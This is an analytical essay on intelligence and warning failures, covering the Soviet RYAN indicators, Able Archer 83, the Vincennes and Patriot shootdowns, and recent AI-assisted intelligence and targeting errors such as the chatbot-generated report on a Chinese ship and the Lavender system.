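A sign is useful only to the extent that it is more common before an attack than at other times. Suppose Pentagon staff would work late before 90% of attacks but also work late in 60% of ordinary crises. Seeing them work late in a crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.5. Analysts who see ten such signs and treat them as independent will multiply the odds by almost 58. But one emergency meeting about a hijacked airliner could cause all ten, in which case together they would be little more evidence of an attack than one of them alone.

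A long list of indicators is also likely to produce some hits by chance. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could at least partly cover 226 of the 292 indicators. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in a quiet month, the Stasi would see about 11 in an average quiet month.

KGB officers knew the list had problems. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, recorded in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) that Lev Shapkin, a KGB general, warned against being deceived by the large number of signs. Shapkin also saw the opposite danger, that the United States could attack without doing most of the things on the list, because about a third of its nuclear forces were always at high readiness. He wanted to keep only the signs that an attacker could not avoid giving, but the list still had 292 entries two years later.

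### Reports that confirmed the fear

Gordievsky described RYAN as a vicious circle. Headquarters required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it, then became alarmed by the reports and asked for more.

Worry at headquarters could produce more reports of warning signs, and so more worry, even if every officer reported truthfully. Suppose the lights in a defense ministry burn late on 30 nights a year, for ordinary reasons. An officer who walks past once a week will report about four late nights. If headquarters grows worried and orders a nightly check, the officer will report 30, a sevenfold increase, even though the ministry has not changed its behavior. Headquarters could have corrected for this by recording how often officers looked and how often they saw nothing, but it mostly wanted to hear about signs of war.

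Diplomacy could also count as a sign of preparations for an attack. After Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed deep cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986, the United States consulted its allies. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986), a monthly report on preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, records these consultations. The catalogue listed unusual consultations among NATO governments as an indicator, so officers recorded them regardless of their subject.

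Wolf noted that the KGB gave officers abroad individual assignments drawn from the list but withheld the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid stock answers. That would have made it harder for officers to report an indicator to headquarters as if they had observed it, but they would still have known what kind of news was welcome.

It is uncertain how much the circle raised Soviet fears. Gordievsky is the main source for the claim that officers sent reports they did not believe, and historians have not found the monthly RYAN reports from 1983. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, recalled the program as a stream of regular reports that no country was planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. If the 1983 reports were similar, they were more likely to calm headquarters than frighten it.

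### Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

The case for a war scare starts with the KGB's February 1983 instructions, which warned officers that an attack would probably come under the guise of maneuvers. Some events that autumn also matched entries in the KGB's later catalogue of warning signs. The United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, and staff in NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise put on protective suits and used a new format for nuclear messages. During the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. A week after it ended, the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish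 from preparations for aggression. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the fear was genuine and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive agrees that the fear was genuine but finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

Miles replies that East German military intelligence described the exercise's plot in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. A Stasi spy inside NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real release order. Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came before the Politburo, and its next meeting dealt with domestic business. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on November 9, just as the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons,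 when a frightened government would have wanted its forces ready. Miles also points out that Soviet commanders had readily accepted that the satellite alarm in September was false.

The two sides sometimes rely on the same witness. General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces said that his unit went on combat alert during the exercise, but also that commanders knew NATO was not planning a nuclear strike. Andropov had told the Stasi's chief in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, then added, "Maybe I am wrong." The Archive quotes the remark as a sign that he thought an attack possible, while Miles quotes the first part as a sign that he did not expect one.

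Miles has the better case about the exercise itself. The early end of the alert is hard to explain if leaders expected an attack that week, although much of his evidence consists of interviews with former officials decades later, and the KGB's archives remain closed. The general fear of war is better documented, and Miles does not deny that tension was high. The evidence is weakest for the claim that RYAN turned that fear into a near-launch. The catalogue that matches the exercise dates from 1984, so the KGB may have added some entries because of what it saw in 1983. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987) describes that year's Able Archer simply as a staff exercise.

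American analysts also misjudged intent, without using a computer model. In two 1984 estimates, they wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board objected to their certainty and wanted analysts to set out every plausible explanation of Soviet behavior, give each a rough probability, and consider how bad it would be to wrongly reject it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought a real war scare unlikely and still advised the president to act cautiously in case it was real.

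### Machine learning and intent

Rautenbach describes a modern successor to RYAN that would continuously analyze troop movements, supply lines, communications and other intelligence to predict a nuclear threat before any launch. He thinks militaries may already be pursuing this, but he names no nuclear system that does it. His closest real example is RAID, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to predict the goals, movements and possibly even the emotions of enemy forces five hours ahead. He takes that description from another scholar and does not report how well RAID worked. Predicting a unit's movements a few hours ahead is also a much narrower task than judging whether a government will start a nuclear war.

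More recent evidence adds little, because Admiral Correll named no system when he spoke about AI for strategic warning, and the military's software for processing intercepted signals may supply facts about an enemy without estimating its intent. As far as the public record shows, a learned model that estimates the likelihood of a nuclear attack for national leaders is still only a proposal.

Experts also disagree about whether leaders would act on such an estimate. Rautenbach reports that participants in SIPRI workshops in 2020 found it hard to believe that a state would strike first on an algorithm's estimate alone. They expected leaders to wait until early warning sensors detected something. Rautenbach is less confident, arguing that people may be impatient in a crisis, that they may come to trust machines almost without question, and that waiting for the sensors would defeat the purpose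 of a prediction. That last point holds only if the purpose is to strike first, because a government could also use a prediction to send submarines to sea, move its leaders or telephone its rival. Even if a government waits for the sensors, a high estimate makes a false alarm from them more convincing.

### No attacks to learn from

Rautenbach compares nuclear forecasting to software that predicts where crimes will occur. Police have records of many thousands of burglaries, but nobody has ever attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons. The only two nuclear attacks, both in August 1945, came at the end of a long war against a country that had no nuclear weapons.

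Without examples of an attack, developers cannot measure how often a model would detect a real one. A program that printed "no attack" every month would have been right every month since September 1945. False alarms are easier to test for, but the limited data leaves their rate uncertain. If a model reviewed 40 years of past data month by month and never wrongly predicted an attack, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 480 months by a standard statistical rule, or about one false alarm every 13 years.

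Developers lack real cases to train the model on, and any substitute requires them to assume what a nuclear attack would look like. They could use simulated attacks, but these contain only what their designers imagined. They could train the model on normal activity and have it flag departures, but a summit or a terrorist attack is also a departure. The KGB faced the same lack of cases, and Schaefer and colleagues think its researchers were probably drawing on Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. Some of the KGB's indicators, such as the stockpiling of oil and the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war.

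Conventional crises are the best substitute for examples of preparation for nuclear war, and machine learning has an advantage over RYAN in using them. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and did not invade, then massed them again and invaded in February 2022. A developer could hide the outcomes of many such buildups from a model and test whether it can tell which ones led to an invasion. The KGB had no comparable way to find out which of its 292 indicators were worthless. Modern models can also compare far more data than the KGB's clerks could, including years of satellite images of the same bases, and can learn from the record that officials working late at a ministry are weak evidence of a coming attack.

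But a model that can predict invasions may still be unable to predict a nuclear strike. An army takes weeks to assemble in the open, while missiles on permanent alert need almost no visible preparation. Shapkin raised this objection to the indicator list, and more data would not remove it. A model that predicts conventional war well might give leaders unjustified confidence in its nuclear estimates.

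A government that learned which signs the model weighted most could also suppress them before an attack, or produce them deliberately to make its rival waste effort or back down. The same tricks can fool human analysts. The KGB hoped to avoid this by obtaining the enemy's decision documents, but its agents never got them, so it relied on what they could see from outside. Most satellites and sensors provide the same kind of evidence.

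Software could recreate the vicious circle even without officers who send alarming reports to please their superiors. If a model's estimate rises and analysts respond by pointing more satellites at the suspected country, they will find more trucks, more night work and more radio traffic, and the estimate may rise again. Developers could reduce this effect by including how hard analysts searched as an input to the model, counting the signs that did not appear, and keeping part of the collection on a fixed schedule regardless of the estimate.

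They would have much less control over the other country's reaction. If one side disperses its bombers because a model has raised its estimate of the chance of an attack, the other side will see a standard sign of war. During Able Archer, American officers saw parts of the Soviet forces go on unusual alert and chose not to raise their own. The board thought they were right but noted that they had acted on instinct, since nobody had given them guidance on what the Soviet alert might mean.

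## The Aegis and Patriot shootdowns

No one is known to have launched nuclear weapons because of a wrong assessment, but air defense crews have several times shot down aircraft that posed no threat. They too have minutes at most to judge whether an object on radar is an attack. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the computerized Aegis combat system, destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. The official inquiries support the common description of the British jet's loss as a case of automation bias. Writers often describe the *Vincennes* shootdown the same way, but the ship's computer had the right data and the crew believed something else.

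### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route led toward the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct what happened next. The times and altitudes below come from their report, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

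| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis (feet) | On the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just after takeoff | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
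| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain, who decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from takeoff until the missile hit. But 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, the petty officer who relayed information about air threats began reporting that the aircraft was descending. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, noted that the petty officer's own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have read the correct altitude on his console, but he didn't check it and told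 Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was diving toward the ship. He later said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was following the speedboats on a large display that could not show altitude.

The crew was also wrong about the airliner's transponder, a device that answers an identification signal with a code. Flight 655 sent 6760 in Mode III, which airliners use, though military aircraft can use it too. The identification supervisor reported code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, although Aegis never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. The crew had intelligence linking code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The signal was probably real but came from another aircraft. The supervisor's device read replies only from a selected area, which he had to move by hand. He left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, and atmospheric conditions that day could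 have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

The airliner's track number changed as well. The *Vincennes* first reported the plane to other ships as track 4474, but within a few minutes its number was 4131. By 10:22, 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, and a fire-control operator called up that aircraft's data for five seconds. Anyone else who used the old number would have read the wrong altitude and speed. Fogarty ruled out a related fault, in which the data link between ships gives two aircraft the same number at once. But the tapes did not record what Rogers and his two main advisers did at their consoles, so nobody can tell whether one of them looked up the wrong aircraft.

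### Stress and expectation

The testimony differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment", in which the petty officer, once convinced he was tracking an F-14, unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty also considered a simpler mistake. The distance to the aircraft really was falling, and the petty officer may have confused distance with altitude on his screen, or read out distances that others heard as altitudes.

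The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the July 4 weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Everyone also knew about the frigate *Stark*, whose captain had decided not to fire on an approaching Iraqi jet the year before and lost 37 sailors. On their own ship, one gun had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment off the desks.

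Past radio challenges may have misled the crew too. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and two were airliners. But in the week ending July 13, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control center in the region. A crew that judged by those challenges would have greatly underestimated how many of the aircraft around it were civilian.

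Some people did suspect that the aircraft was an airliner. One officer on the *Vincennes* called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Two sailors on the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged that it was an airliner, and their captain considered it no threat. But the *Sides* was not in the gunfight, the aircraft was not heading for it, and the captain seems to have thought that even an F-14 could do little harm to a ship.

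The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and could have attacked from its true altitude. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. The sequence of events fits both views. While the altitude reports were still correct, Rogers announced that he would fire at 20 miles, which supports Crowe. But Rogers then held fire, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar, and gave the order only after he heard that the aircraft was descending.

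Crowe also argued that the F-14 label made little difference. Without it, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have treated it the same way. He meant this as a defense of Rogers, but it also means that an unknown aircraft approaching the ship had to prove itself harmless. Flight 655 had little chance of doing so, because its pilot was busy with air traffic control and probably not listening to the emergency frequency the ship was using.

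### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the operator can only stop one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, though crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

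On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and followed the rules of engagement in firing. Both airmen died. The British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found failures at almost every step:

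- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them.
- The Tornado's transponder did not answer the battery's encrypted signal. Its power supply had probably failed without setting off a warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could not use a simpler code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded the settings.
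- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to recognizing false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

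Commanders responded by adding a safeguard that contributed to the next shootdown. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for over 35 years, batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but left their launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a second look before anything fired. In early April, radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the computers were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found and shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies Lieutenant Nathan White as one of the dead.

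After the order, nobody had to approve the shot, although operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting it. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews did as the Army had trained them and probably did not know they had hit an aircraft. He also attributes the Tornado's loss to automatic mode, whereas the British summary says only that the crew launched the missile.

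In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US F-16, whose pilot bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says only that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Its public summary does not say what engagement mode the battery was in, how the battery had classified the F-16 or how long the pilot had to decide. The incident does show that the person being tracked, rather than the system's operator, may be the one who acts on a mistaken warning. A pilot who believes an enemy radar has found the aircraft may attack before the Patriot crew has decided anything.

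### Rare missiles among thousands of friendly flights

The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in many training exercises. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes did not share and match their tracks as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its most useful finding for nuclear warning is that, in 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a very low error rate, yet two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, destroyed a friendly aircraft. The crews had learned to trust the software in a way that made sense for heavy missile attacks but was dangerous when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

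Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-total automation was reasonable there, because in a nuclear war people would accept great risk and have no time to approve each shot. But Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, and its software handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its position after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles overshadowed reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

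Hawley warned Army developers about this in 1992, to no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a general asked him how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works and then stepping in when it fails, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be. The Army changed its training so that crews now practice cases like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's labels. The Air Force took over authority to approve Patriot shots. But training did not become much longer, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests when events departed from the script. Hawley doesn't oppose automation, because a crew that trusted it too little could be overwhelmed by a mass missile attack.

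### Automation bias, algorithm aversion or neither

The Tornado shootdown comes closest to automation bias. The Patriot crew followed a wrong classification, which is an error of commission, and a short wait might have exposed it. But they had almost no other information. The jet's transponder was silent, headquarters was hard to reach, and the rules allowed them to fire. The Army, more than the crew, relied too heavily on the software, and had taught its crews to trust it even after earlier tests had shown similar errors.

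The F/A-18 shootdown fits the label less well. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not think he was accepting the computer's advice to fire. He either did not know or had forgotten that the system would then fire. Automation still left him very little control, because his order to prepare worked as permission to shoot. A log would still have recorded a human command just before the launch.

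The *Vincennes* crew acted against correct data, which is almost the opposite of the mistake the Tornado's attackers made. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of automation bias among West Point cadets, gives the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

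The Department of Defense inquiry does not support that statement. Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude and recorded its transponder code. Those data were consistent with an airliner, but Aegis did not identify the aircraft as one. Crowe wrote that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to make that judgment, and operators assigned both the first label, "unknown-assumed enemy", and the F-14 tag. The civilian code could not prove that the aircraft was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent Mode III codes and flew along airline routes.

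The inquiry also describes no general distrust of the computer. The identification supervisor believed a code on an electronic device but linked it to the wrong aircraft. The petty officer misread or distorted his display. The air-warfare officer never looked at his and relied on colleagues instead, which is the closest the crew came to algorithm aversion. But algorithm aversion, as Kahn and colleagues also use the term, requires a recommendation for people to reject, and Aegis made none. Confirmation bias, the habit of noticing and remembering whatever fits an existing belief, describes the crew better.

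The Aegis example gives some reason to doubt that more human judgment is always safer. By Fogarty's account, the airliner might have survived if Rogers had used only the computer's data. But Aegis displayed no clear message that the aircraft was climbing on an airline route, so the case cannot show whether the crew would have believed such a message or dismissed it, as they dismissed the officer who suggested the aircraft was an airliner.

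### How automation changed the operator's job

Early accounts of the *Vincennes* inquiry blamed the crew, and Time headlined its article *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Crowe agreed that Aegis had worked as designed but thought the design needed work. He and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had visited a replica of the control room and felt that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents.

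In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defense systems and studied failures in which such systems destroyed airliners or friendly aircraft. They find that as designers handed more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and their remaining role became "minimal but impossibly complex". Several of the short-range systems can detect and engage a target in about six seconds. An operator can hardly deliberate in that time, so human control may be only nominal. Bode and Watts worry that militaries have come to accept this as normal without openly deciding to, and that this practice could undercut efforts to write meaningful human control into law.

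Under one proposal, operators have real control only if they understand how the system reaches its decisions and where it tends to fail, know enough about the wider situation, and can scrutinize the machine's judgment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. They knew too little about how the software could misclassify a friendly jet, lacked information about other aircraft in the area, and had a minute to question a system they had learned to trust.

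The argument fits the *Vincennes* less well. Its crew were actively involved, and Rogers turned the firing key himself. They struggled because Aegis gave them a great deal of data during a gunfight, and the decisive figure was on a small screen that nobody responsible for the decision checked. Bode and Watts are still right that "human error" is an incomplete explanation. But because they chose incidents that ended in disaster, their cases cannot show how often operators of the same systems catch a machine's mistakes.

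### What carries over to nuclear warning

Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, about as long as missile-warning crews have before their first report. Nuclear attacks are also far rarer than nine missiles among 41,000 flights, so in calm periods most alarms could be false even from a tool much more accurate than Patriot.

Expectation would affect a nuclear crew in the same way. The intelligence about the July 4 weekend worked like a strategic warning, and the crews treated silence as a further sign of hostility. Silence is strong evidence of hostility only if harmless aircraft nearly always answer, but the Tornado had a broken transponder and the airliner's pilot was probably tuned to other frequencies. A government could make the same mistake if a rival didn't answer the hotline or if, as in 1995, a launch notice never reached the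 radar crews.

Agreement among people, like agreement among sensors that share software, may not be independent confirmation. Three other sailors supported the report that Flight 655 was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion separately. They were listening to the same busy voice circuits. Officers on a missile-warning conference could also repeat one confident assessment until it was mistaken for several independent ones.

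The *Vincennes* shootdown also complicates the case for giving warning officers independent evidence. The correct altitude was on a console directly in front of the air-warfare officer, who had the training to read it and the authority to correct the report. He had little time, but he needed only a glance. For such evidence to help, officers would need to practice checking it until it became routine, and the most important figures would have to appear on the display they were already watching. The F/A-18 shootdown shows that a last-minute safeguard can be dangerous if the people using it do not know exactly what the next command will do. The same could be true of changes to nuclear alert procedures made during a crisis.

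Other features of the shootdowns are less relevant to nuclear warning. The Tornado's attackers and Rogers could fire in self-defense, whereas a missile warning passes through several command posts before it reaches the president. But extra layers of review help only if the reviewers have their own information. Rogers asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who agreed to the shot and told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no live data link, so unlike the bomber command's officers in 1979 and 1980, he could not check the report himself.

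A president would have no radar console to check, but a president and senior advisers are better placed than a ship's captain to ask whether an attack makes political sense. Rogers had little reason to ask that because speedboats were firing at his ship.

The largest difference is in the consequences of each mistake. Rogers believed that he might lose his ship if he waited and would destroy one hostile aircraft if he fired. Even for Safeguard, a false alarm would mainly have wasted interceptors. A president who launches on a false alarm starts a nuclear war and so has strong reason to demand much more certainty than Rogers did, though the higher stakes do not make a false warning easier to recognize.

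## Errors in AI-assisted intelligence and targeting since 2023

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had minutes at most to check what they believed. Intelligence analysts and target planners usually have longer, but they too have approved wrong assessments that AI helped to produce. In spring 2026, one such assessment almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Reporters have also linked AI to wrongly chosen targets in Gaza and to the bombing of an Iranian school, although AI's role in the bombing is still unclear.

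| Where it went wrong | Chinese ship, 2026 | Lavender, from 2023 | Minab school, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Unknown | Unclear | Probably outdated |
| Model | Misidentified the cargo | Reportedly wrong up to 10% of the time | No public evidence of a model error |
| Analyst | Passed on the chatbot's answer | Often approved targets in seconds | Reportedly missed a note about the school |
| Procedure | No common standard for checking AI output | No duty to examine the raw intelligence | Old entries not rechecked before the strike |
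| Command decision | Prepared to board before checking the evidence | Reportedly accepted the error rate | Struck 1,000 targets in a day |

### The Chinese ship

CNN first reported the incident on September 18, 2026, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An intelligence report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran that spring, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Four anonymous sources said the military then planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's text at length.

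The U.S. military nearly boarded a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Officials found the error when they looked more closely at a report on the cargo just before the operation. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

The analyst responsible worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, as Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) notes. In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) writes that the analyst first asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts to reach its conclusion. The reformatting may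 have done as much damage as the chatbot's original answer, because the familiar format hid the chatbot's role from the report's readers.

The Pentagon has not publicly given its account. Schuler writes that it did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story reports that it declined to comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

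CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made up its conclusion. That may be right, but the chatbot could also have misread an ambiguous entry, such as a machine part with both civilian and nuclear uses. Or it could have combined an accurate manifest with a misleading intercept, in which case the error would be partly due to the data.

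Nobody has said publicly why officials took a second look. If they always review the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the procedure worked, though very late, but if one person happened to become suspicious, the military was lucky. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the mistake, but CNN reported that other officials did.

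The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source. In 1993 American officials insisted that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the standoff ended after several weeks without fighting. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but it would not necessarily have led to war with China. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots.

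### Who trusted the machine?

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, considers the ship case a textbook example of automation bias. That may describe the analyst, who passed on a wrong answer, but as Keating acknowledges, CNN's report does not specify exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. An analyst who already suspected the ship might have asked a leading question and accepted the answer because it matched the suspicion, which would be confirmation bias. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the analyst's prompts and a record of what the analyst checked afterwards.

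Ordinary carelessness is another possible explanation. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes this worse because analysts can more easily feel confident while seeing less of the evidence.

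As far as the public accounts show, the commanders did not know that AI had written the report. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work, so automation bias is a poor explanation for their mistake. A label might have prompted them to check sooner, but it would not have identified which claim to doubt, and readers would learn to ignore it if most reports soon carried the same one.

Hidden nuclear cargo is rare, which should have made everyone cautious, as with missile alarms in calm times. If one manifest in 10,000 conceals nuclear components and a chatbot wrongly flags one in 100 of the harmless ones, it will flag about 100 harmless ships for every ship carrying such components. An analyst who had found the chatbot right 99% of the time on everyday questions could easily trust it far too much on this one.

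The military had no common procedure for catching the mistake. Schuler reports that its organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models at all classification levels.

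By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In October, GAO reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). An office with three people would struggle to set and enforce a standard for the whole department, though neither finding concerns the chatbot in the ship case.

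### Lavender and the errors commanders accepted

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly identifies suspected Hamas members as bombing targets. Keating recounts a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that, early in the Gaza war, military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The magazine's investigation, published in April 2024, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 of them. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

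At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of those 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly. Reviewing all 37,000 for 20 seconds each would take about 200 hours. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or roughly a month's work for 100 officers. A large army could probably have found those officers, so if the reporting is accurate, the short reviews were a choice to move faster.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Even if that is the rule, officers may have ignored it under pressure, so the denial does not fully answer the testimony about what they did. But the testimony is anonymous, and outsiders have no log of the reviews to check it against.

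The same investigation reported that the army had checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved the system for widespread use. On that account, commanders knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and accepted that error rate. An officer who approved a target in 20 seconds was carrying out their policy, although the phrase "rubber stamp" suggests automation bias, in which officers trust the software too much. Training officers to be more skeptical would have changed little unless commanders also gave them more time and permission to reject targets.

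The 10% figure is uncertain too. The army presumably judged the sample against its own intelligence files, so an error in those files could have made a wrong target look correct. The figure also excludes bystanders killed in strikes on correctly identified militants, because commanders decided separately how many civilian deaths to accept.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was one of 1,000 targets US forces struck that day. Palantir's command-and-control software, the Maven Smart System, enabled the barrage, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Keating. Keating writes that outdated data in the system probably caused the strike, but that questions remain about Maven's role.

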